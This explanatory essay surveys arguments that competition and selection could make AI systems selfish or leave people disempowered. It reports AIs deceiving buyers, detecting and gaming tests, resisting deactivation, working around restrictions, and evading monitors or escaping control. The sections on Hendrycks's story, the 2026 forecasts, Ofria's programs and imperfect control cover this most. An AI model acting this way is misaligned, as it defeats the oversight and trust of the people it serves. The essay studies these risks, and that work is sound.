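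When conscription ended, citizens of democracies fared much better than horses had. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and France phased out conscription around 2000, and neither country took away anyone's vote. Taxes on the rich did fall, with the top American rate going from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though for many reasons besides the end of the draft. Voting rights can therefore outlast the need for conscripts, but both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes. AI might reduce that need too, which would be a much harder test.

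### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from armies to the whole of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

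In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people lose those wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces.

States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, as a partial precedent for a state without this dependence. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens the same way, and it would have less to fear from revolt or mutiny if its police and soldiers were automated.

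Ideas could once spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This gave people crude protection against harmful ideas. AI systems can now spread ideas too, including ones that don't benefit people. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted its conversations, and the posts became part of the material on which developers train new models. Models from other companies could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

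Competition penalises firms and governments that keep people in jobs AI does better. People cannot safely count on one system, such as government, to correct another, such as the economy, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying against laws that would restrain them.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in decisions, while in the worse one they can no longer afford necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI to seek power or disobey its users.

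### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that machines could ever make human labour worthless, mainly because of comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who infer that most workers will have useful tasks even in a highly automated economy.

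The post then shows why this did not save the horse. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul a ton of goods 5 miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul a ton 50 miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But each acre the horse ploughs means only 5 ton-miles less hauling, while each acre the tractor ploughs means 10 less, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

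If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $2 a day, and a farmer who spends $1 a day on its upkeep will keep it. If better trucks push the rate down to 5 cents, the horse brings in only 50 cents a day and the farmer gets rid of it, even though its comparative advantage has not changed. Comparative advantage guarantees that the weaker party can do something useful, but that work may not pay enough to live on.

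A reader of the post reasonably asked why horses became too expensive to keep when tractors had made horse feed cheaper and a horse could still plough as much as ever. The reply was that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper. AI might reduce the cost of living much more broadly than tractors reduced the cost of keeping a horse, which would help people whose wages were falling.

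To explore this, the reply sketches a simple model:

output = A₁ × L^α × K₁^(1−α) + A₂ × K₂

The first term is production by people (L) using equipment (K₁), and the second is fully automated production using separate equipment (K₂). A₁ and A₂ measure how productive the two technologies are. Investors put their money where it earns most, so when automation improves, equipment moves away from workers and each worker produces less. Wages fall unless A₁ grows at least 1 − α times as fast as A₂. With the traditional value of one third for 1 − α, if automation improves by 10% a year, the technology that assists people has to improve by about 3.3% a year. If that technology improves by only 2% a year, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

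The model leaves out most of what matters in a real economy, including price changes. But it suggests that the kind of technology people develop matters as well as how fast they develop it, and that policy could affect the outcome.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining it in economic terms. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which is useful but not essential. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may still do some of the supplementary work entirely themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated",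 because the computing power would be needed for more important work.

In this model, people keep working because computing power has other uses, a version of the comparative advantage argument. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare it to the idea that people might find it worthwhile to trade with ants.

Wages in the model approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If replacing a day of somebody's work takes computing worth $200, the wage for that day is about $200, and it is only about $5 if the same computing is worth $5. Whether that is a living wage depends on how scarce computing power is compared with food, housing and energy.

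Labour's share of income falls towards zero even if wages don't. Suppose all human work is worth as much as one unit of computing power. When the economy has one unit, workers receive half of all income, and when it has 99 units they receive 1%. Their pay is the same in both cases, and the owners of the computers receive the rest. So in this model, workers could be comfortable but have very little economic influence, which is the milder of the outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe.

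### Ownership

Unlike horses, people own houses, savings, shares and government bonds, so they could live on what AI produces even if nobody wanted their labour. If the economy grew to 20 times its present size and ordinary households owned 5% of it, their income from that share would equal the whole of today's economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that ownership or redistribution could keep people prosperous, at least for some time, but probably would not keep them in control. It cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who gives the example of England's landed aristocrats. They held most of the country's wealth and power at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost ground to entrepreneurs. Owners might also have to let AI systems manage their investments, because markets would move too fast for people to follow.

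The aristocracy is a partly reassuring precedent, because many landowners stayed rich for generations after they stopped running the country, even as their relative wealth declined. However, they could rely on courts and police to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues would ask why a state that no longer needed its citizens should keep protecting what they own. Many people own almost nothing and would need the state's help from the start.

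### Voting and the law

Leontief answered that citizens would vote themselves an income. Pensioners show that this can work. Most no longer do paid work, but democratic governments spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote. Supporting them is easier than supporting a whole population without jobs, though, because younger workers fund much of this spending and expect the same treatment later.

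Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments have little they can withhold from the government, which gains power over them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on what to propose, how to draft it and what existing law meant.

Norway is a counterexample to the rentier states. It became rich from oil after 1970, yet remained a democracy and built a large public fund. But it was already a stable democracy when the oil came in, and its government still relies on its people's work and taxes. If it mattered that democracy came before oil, countries have good reason to settle who owns AI and who receives its profits while workers can still strike and soldiers refuse orders.

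The proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment* include taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. The paper predicts that restrictions on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power. According to the paper, nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

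Some groups stay out of such competition. Amish farmers still work with horses because their communities restrict the use of tractors. A reader of the post on horses joked that, to a horse, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. The Amish can farm this way because no neighbour is trying to conquer them and because they depend on a much more powerful society, the United States, which protects their land by law and chooses to leave them alone.

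*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and similar work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. The criticism has some force, because unemployment on the scale they describe could bring strikes, new laws or a political crisis that stopped the process. An interruption would also give people time to strengthen the protections they already have.

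But the argument only requires that AI eventually become a general substitute for human work, and a pause may not prevent that. The spread of tractors slowed during the Great Depression and farmers began to breed more horses, but most farms could do without horses before the colts born in the mid-1930s were ten years old.

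## Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. He thinks the competition that spreads AI systems will also change them, so that the ones that spread furthest will tend to act against human interests. This goes further than *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people can lose power even to AI systems that do exactly what their users ask, much as tractors replaced horses without having aims of their own.

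Others had expected something similar before him. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought economic and political pressure would eventually make these organisms at least as capable as humans, which might lead the two to compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), worried that minds that care about play, art or friendship might lose out to minds devoted entirely to reproducing.

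Hendrycks thinks AI systems are going through natural selection now. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on his argument, quotes a more reassuring view from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who reasons that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

### The two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition leaves developers and users little room to choose safer systems. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. A few careful developers could not prevent this, since others would build less considerate agents that outcompete theirs.

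Hendrycks uses "selfish" in its biological sense, which does not require intent. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, causing an estimated quarter of cub deaths. This helps spread the lions' own genes, though they are not trying to do so. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. He also counts an AI as selfish if it is generous only to other AIs, because it helps spread information like its own.

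This definition is so broad that it arguably covers both a combine harvester and an AI that lies to its owners to avoid deactivation. Evidence that AIs will be selfish in the sense that a harvester is selfish is easy to find, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether they will lie.

Hendrycks argues in his lecture slides that selection among AIs is close to certain, and that how dangerous it is depends on how intense the competition is, how much AIs vary and how fast they adapt. He contrasts this with older accounts in which a single AI with a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, takes over the world. He thinks such an AI would do rather badly among rivals that didn't share its goal. He compares the AIs he fears to an invasive species.

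Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. Companies adapt AI agents to their own work and give them limits such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies replace that limit with "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser rule have more options, so they do better whenever a profitable crime is easy to hide. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first, but stop after months without an error. They set vaguer goals, then give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In time AIs develop the next AIs, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering.

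Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, restate the argument and add that people have only "nominal influence" over which AIs spread. Their example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too. This is good evidence that competition can change a company's plans, but it doesn't show that either company preferred a more selfish model to a less selfish one.

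### Variation, retention and differential fitness

Hendrycks argues that selection will act on AIs because they will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many AIs rather than one, because armies, firms and individuals want different things, several AIs can work in parallel, and a varied group often makes better judgements than a single expert. He does not think this gives AIs a reason to keep humans around for variety, because humans would improve a group of AIs no more than toddlers would improve a jury.

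Variety also affects the speed of evolution. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher, a simple version of which follows from the Price equation if one treats fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

change in average fitness = variance of fitness ÷ average fitness

In the earlier example, half of the purchasing agents leave 1.0 copies each and half leave 1.2. The variance is 0.01 and the average is 1.1, so average fitness rises by about 0.009 in one cycle. If the faster agents left 1.4 copies, it would rise by about 0.033, so doubling the gap more than triples the change. Selection acts only on differences in fitness, so it would not favour any of a thousand assistants that had different tones of voice but all spread equally fast.

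Hendrycks calls inheritance "retention", and he thinks it does not require an AI to reproduce itself. Someone can copy an AI, modify it, train another to imitate it, or reuse the data and design that made it successful. The Price equation requires only some resemblance between successive versions. This answers the objection that AIs can't evolve until they can build their own successors, though for now people produce most of the new versions.

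Web browsers are his main illustration. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs, extensions and a pop-up blocker. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's market power, but people found it slow and insecure. Microsoft retired it in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads through a rival's product. The example illustrates inheritance without self-reproduction well, but it supports the rest of his case less well, because Chrome won by giving users what they wanted. Hendrycks accepts that many things evolve harmlessly, but says agents differ because they can act on the world by themselves.

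He also stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take. Suppose a variant starts as one in a million of a population and has a 1% advantage per generation. It would need about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. That is about 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, 27 years with a new version every week, and about two months with a new version every hour.

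Faster copying only helps if better variants can be told from worse ones just as quickly. A customer may take months to notice that an agent cheats, and until then the agent loses no business for it. This limit would matter less if AIs did the choosing, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some AIs will eventually decide which others to copy and how to modify them.

Several traits could make one AI fitter than another. Being useful helps, as does merely seeming useful, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. An AI also survives longer if its owners find it hard to remove. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other tied into a company's daily operations. The second is more likely to be running in ten years, whether or not it cares about surviving. Gaining money and influence also helps, because an AI with more resources can do more for its owner.

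Hendrycks believes competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models acquired abilities that their makers had not predicted. Developers gave up transparency for performance, and Hendrycks is right that this makes AI harder to check. But he lists only the properties that got worse, and leaves out improvements such as a modern language model's ability to follow an instruction not to do something, which Deep Blue lacked.

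### Humans and AIs compared

Hendrycks expects AIs to surpass people at practically everything. Computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so he suggests that an AI might do the equivalent of 11 days' thinking every second. A person can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI could maintain millions. An AI can copy itself perfectly, whereas a human child takes nine months to gestate and about 20 years to raise and educate, and differs from both parents.

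The figure of 11 days compares the speed of individual parts rather than whole minds. A language model needs many billions of operations to produce a single word, so it is faster than a person, but by far less than a factor of a million. The rest of the comparison doesn't depend on this figure.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary species of humans. Its members never die of old age, think and act 30% faster every year, and can create adult offspring for a few thousand dollars each. After 20 years they would be about 190 times as fast as when they started. Such a species would very likely end up with more influence over the future than ordinary people.

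### Why AIs might not cooperate with people

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry companions, and people help strangers. Hendrycks therefore looks at why cooperation evolves and asks whether the same causes would lead AIs to treat people well.

Reciprocity is the exchange of favours. In the standard model, helping someone pays if

chance of meeting again × benefit of the returned favour > cost of helping

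An AI that needs people has a reason to help them, but if the most a person can offer is worth less than what the AI gives up by helping, repeated interaction won't make helping worthwhile. Farmers made a similar calculation when they got rid of horses that could still plough. Hendrycks remarks that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Similarly, a good reputation among humans is valuable to an AI only while humans have something to give.

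Kinship favours altruism when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states this rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the error. He observes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, yet this kinship has not led people to treat cows well. AIs would have much more in common with one another than with people, so kinship would probably make them favour their own kind.

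However, the rule counts copies of the trait that causes the helping, which is not quite the same as overall resemblance. Today an AI that helps people may well spread its helpfulness, because satisfied users lead developers to make more AIs like it. This form of reciprocity lasts only as long as people decide what to copy.

Hendrycks has similar doubts about competition between groups, which can favour members who sacrifice for their group. A mixed group of humans and AIs would beat a group of only AIs only if the humans contributed something. Groups that are kind to their own members can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

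Hendrycks points out that moral reasoning would lead very intelligent AIs to treat people well only if three things are true. Reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs must choose to act on them. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about a third. He is especially doubtful that the truths would be good for humans. An AI that wanted to maximise total happiness might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant's ethics would not lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they flourished.

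These arguments are most convincing for AIs that no longer need anything from people. They apply much less before then, when people could still decide which AIs reach that point.

### Remedies and their limits

Hendrycks expects no single safeguard to work on its own, and recommends combining several imperfect ones, as health authorities do in a pandemic. He discusses the objectives that developers train AIs to pursue, safety mechanisms inside the AI, and institutions.

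Objectives are hard to specify. Researchers once trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same three targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire, without finishing the race. Even an objective that an AI pursues faithfully may be a bad one. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates for different ethical theories in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be correct. If someone gave utilitarianism a 40% chance and two rivals 30% each, utilitarianism would get 40% of the delegates and each rival 30%. The delegates would bargain and vote, which should keep any one theory from going to extremes.

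Rewarding good behaviour can also teach an AI to behave well only in tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust fumes. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thinks predatory tendencies have survived thousands of generations of punishment because people who have them restrain themselves when they might get caught. An AI that can recognise a test could survive selection in the same way.

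If developers could read an AI's beliefs, they could check whether it was lying, but Hendrycks argues that it might sincerely believe a dangerous plan was safe. People often deceive themselves, and in one survey 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. Hendrycks also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews each of the AI's proposed actions and blocks the unacceptable ones. Other neural networks could inspect the AI for signs of deception. But the inspecting networks may be too complicated for people to understand, and selection would favour any AI that found a way past them.

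Making each AI safe would not guarantee that a large number of them behave safely together. Hendrycks suggests an alliance of AIs and humans that he calls a Leviathan, after Hobbes. Boehm found that human groups often unite against a would-be tyrant, and AIs with different goals could unite against one that seized too much power. The alliance would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and its AI members might cooperate against people instead. To prevent that, developers could make AIs unable to spread without human help. Hendrycks thinks this might help for a while, but an AI that escaped this restriction would have an advantage over those that had not.

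Governments could regulate AI like aircraft, which they inspect before anyone may fly in them. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades under such rules. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose legal liability for developers, human control over any decision to launch nuclear weapons, and possibly a joint international project to build the most advanced AIs. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs legal rights for the next several decades, because people could not easily remove an AI that had such rights.

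Regulation and international agreements address the problem Hendrycks describes better than the technical measures do. If competition is the problem, a safer design does little good while rivals can ignore it, but a rule that binds everyone changes which designs succeed. Hendrycks seems to agree, because he ends by urging companies and countries to cooperate until the competitive pressure is gone, though he also gives strong reasons to doubt that they will.

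### What "fit" means

Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely an AI spreads, but the word takes on at least three meanings in his argument. Sometimes a fit AI is one that sells well, like Chrome. Sometimes it is one that secures its own survival, for example by making itself hard to remove. When he concludes that AIs will be fitter than humans, he means that they can take our place.

An AI can be fit in one of these ways without being fit in the others. Calculators do arithmetic far better than people and have sold in enormous numbers, but they have not resisted disposal or reduced the human population. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Automation directly shows only that employers prefer a machine for a certain task. The conclusion that AIs will displace people also requires premises 5 and 6 of the general argument, which concern dependence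 and scarce resources. Hendrycks argues that people will become dependent on AIs, but he says much less about what humans and AIs would compete for.

Usefulness to buyers is itself a form of fitness, and it is first on his own list. Whether deception can beat it depends on how often buyers find out. Suppose a deceptive agent leaves 1.2 copies for every one that an honest agent leaves, but its owner scraps it before it can spread if he discovers the deception. If owners discover a fraction q of the deceptive agents in each cycle, their fitness is

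1.2 × (1 − q)

This falls below 1 once q exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. Honest agents spread faster than deceptive ones only when the detection rate is above that threshold. Hendrycks could reply that q will fall, because the agents that survive inspection are the hardest to catch. That is a serious reply, but inspectors can improve too, and evolutionary theory does not settle which side improves faster.

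A better reply is that an AI agent can serve its buyer by harming other people. A company may be pleased with an agent that pollutes a river or deceives a regulator on its behalf. Competition to please buyers then favours harmful agents, and other people need the law to protect them.

The law can change which agent earns more. Suppose a crime brings in $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten. With a fine of $5 million, the crime still yields $500,000 on average. With a fine of $20 million, it loses $1 million on average. An agent told only not to get caught would then obey the law too, provided it judged the risk correctly. Heavy fines can remove this agent's advantage over a law-abiding one, but they put the law-abiding agent ahead only if the other misjudges the risk.

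An AI agent that won't cheat or break the law could outcompete one that will, because people trust it more. Banks, insurers and customers may refuse to deal with an agent that cheats whenever it would benefit. A company that is liable for its agent's crimes may pay extra for one that won't commit them. Hendrycks's claim that more options make an agent more successful holds if nobody else reacts to those options, but in business people usually do. He mentions elsewhere that regulations affect which car designs succeed, and the same could be true of AI agents. His pessimism therefore depends less on evolution than on a political judgement that governments will not set or enforce such rules in time.

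### Tyler Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in April 2023 that Hendrycks had offered a series of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a model. He asked for such a model in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*

Cowen wanted the model to include people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doesn't look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants and doubts that everyone else does, though some buyers may want a ruthless agent. He thought the main question was how much ruthlessness people would choose in different settings, which Hendrycks had hardly addressed.

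Cowen also wanted it to include contracts. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can get good work from an agent whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can in theory get the best level of effort by letting it bear all the gains and losses from its work. An agent that dislikes risk will need some protection from bad luck and will shirk somewhat. If AIs shirked altogether, he added, people would stop investing in them, and selection would then favour humanity.

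The point about pleasing people is strong. Hendrycks does list usefulness as a source of fitness and warns that AIs may learn to fake it, but he does not estimate how the two compare. The point about contracts is weaker. An AI with no property cannot pay for the damage it causes. The contract also has to reward a result that the principal can measure, and Hendrycks's main worry is that AIs will learn to produce the measurement without the result. Cowen limits both points to the early stages of the process, so he and Hendrycks may disagree mostly about how long those stages last and how much people can settle during them.

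Cowen also asked how Hendrycks could justify publicly putting the probability of doom above 80%. The paper does not derive such a figure. A model might not have produced a trustworthy one, but readers could have used it to see which assumptions the pessimism depends on.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Hendrycks was right that there would be many competing AIs. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers all offer their own models.

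He was also right that people would give agents open-ended work and access to their accounts. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through any account the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026).

The forecast that oversight would fade has come partly true. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of a program into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Claude translated nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read closely. But oversight can tighten after something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites,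 in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Hendrycks expected managers to stop checking AIs' work because AIs would prove more reliable than people. They have not done so at every kind of work. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

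AIs have begun to shape other AIs, both by reducing their faults and by introducing new ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults in small models, including deception, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misbehave, and Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. Claude was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence about its motives, but it supports Hendrycks's warning that repeatedly selecting for whatever passes a test can produce something that passes and is still harmful.

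Hendrycks's central prediction is that agents that cut corners will spread faster because they cut corners. This is still unresolved. Claude is one of the leading models and has sometimes worked around its restrictions, but customers may have chosen it in spite of that. Testing the prediction would require comparing agents that differ only in how strictly they follow rules and seeing which ones gain customers.

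## Whether AI is bred like dogs or evolving like wild animals

Hendrycks thinks it matters little whether people or nature determines which AIs multiply, because selection acts on them either way. In *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this difference largely decides whether AIs will be selfish. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher disputed this in 2026, and a debate followed, much of it about dogs, in letters and blog posts.

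### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they call these a bare minimum. For a finer test they turn to a later book in which Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations on graphs called "Darwinian spaces", usually with three axes. Each axis measures one way a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, or how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Empires are marginal cases because they can grow without producing anything that clearly counts as offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

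AI development also differs from textbook Darwinian evolution. Animals inherit traits from their parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and from older models, so separate lineages keep merging. Most genetic changes are small, but engineers can replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people decide which versions to release. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it depends on such decisions.

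Less Darwinian processes such as dog breeding satisfy Lewontin's conditions, as evolution in the wild does, but they need not select for selfishness. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources leaves more descendants in almost any environment, so selfish behaviour evolves again and again. People have often killed dogs that bit them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result.

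Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses the broad meaning of natural selection to show that it acts on AIs, but his conclusion that they will be selfish follows only from the narrow meaning, in which nobody guides the process. The accusation is fair. Hendrycks defends ignoring the distinction on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology, but a biologist can explain poodles and wolves with the same theory and still predict that they will behave differently.

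### Docility in a fierce market

Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself, so AI models easily qualify. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AIs to kill.

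Competition might still override what the breeders want, as it does when every firm cuts corners because its rivals do. Boudry and Friederich respond that flying became much safer even as airlines competed fiercely, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

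Plane crashes harm airlines' own customers, whereas leaded petrol harmed everyone who breathed the fumes. Oil companies competed to sell it for decades until regulators banned it. The airline record therefore supports the claim that breeders can favour docility in a fierce market, but only when buyers or regulators notice the harm and can punish the companies responsible.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in more ways, and that its makers understand less about how it works. They reply that for most of history breeders managed to breed plants and animals without knowing about genes, though potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous.

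An AI that understood how people were choosing might also hide its worst traits from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. For the process to count as Darwinian evolution, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that, but they add that a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI would be just as bad if natural selection were not the cause.

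On a small scale, computer programs have evolved to evade the selection their breeder imposed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. One of them, Charles Ofria, wanted to stop his self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, he tested it in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose. The programs had evolved to recognise the test, which always supplied the same inputs, and to stop copying during it. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

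These programs were far too simple to have aims, so deception can evolve under a breeder without any selfishness to start with. The case also partly supports Boudry and Friederich, since Ofria noticed the deception and changed the test. But his second test failed too, and the programs he was watching were much simpler than a language model.

### The danger both sides grant

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would pose a grave danger to human societies if they went feral, as domesticated animals do when they escape and breed by themselves. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money could evolve over many generations to seek dominance and to resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

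They doubt that even escaped AIs would evolve blindly for long, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. Those systems could still plan for the wrong target. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such errors, because it acts on real results rather than the AIs' own scores. The correction may be slow, and it helps people only if the results that decide which AIs survive are ones people care about.

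### Evolvable AI

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry replied in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warn of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells.

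They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which an open environment selects and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. The distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is close to the one Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral AI.

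Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving from breeding towards evolution in an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites the code of an AI agent, and the system tests the new version and may keep it as a parent for later ones. The agents thus improve their own ability to make improvements. Boudry objects that people are still the breeders, because they chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

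| | Where new variants come from | What decides which are copied |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | Mating and mutation | Breeders |
| House cats | Mating and mutation | Mostly the cats |
| Commercial AI models | Engineers and training | Developers, customers and regulators |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An AI that rewrites code | Scores on tests that people chose |
| Tierra | Random changes to code | Competition for memory and processing time |

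AI can also pass on what it learns. A developer can copy an agent along with everything it has learned on the job, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AIs could improve themselves by design without waiting for lucky mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich think the same facts make the process less Darwinian, which is compatible with it being more dangerous.

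Müller and colleagues think AI could harm people without being cleverer than them. The rabies virus manipulates mammals and has no intelligence. They also expect a self-copying system to eventually divert resources that people need, because humans and AIs share them. Evolving software would first compete for computers and electricity, so the threat to human lives would depend on how much of either it could take before people stopped it.

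### Imperfect control

The same scientists warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape that control. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way, and insects to pesticides.

Unless control is perfect, making it stricter selects more strongly for AI systems that can escape it. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running and 100 of them happen to be hard to detect. A sweep that deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 evasive ones, raising the evasive share from 0.01% to nearly 5%. If the survivors multiply back to a million and defenders repeat the sweep, about 96% of the remaining copies will be evasive. If the first sweep had deleted only 90% of the ordinary copies, it would have raised the evasive share to just 0.05%.

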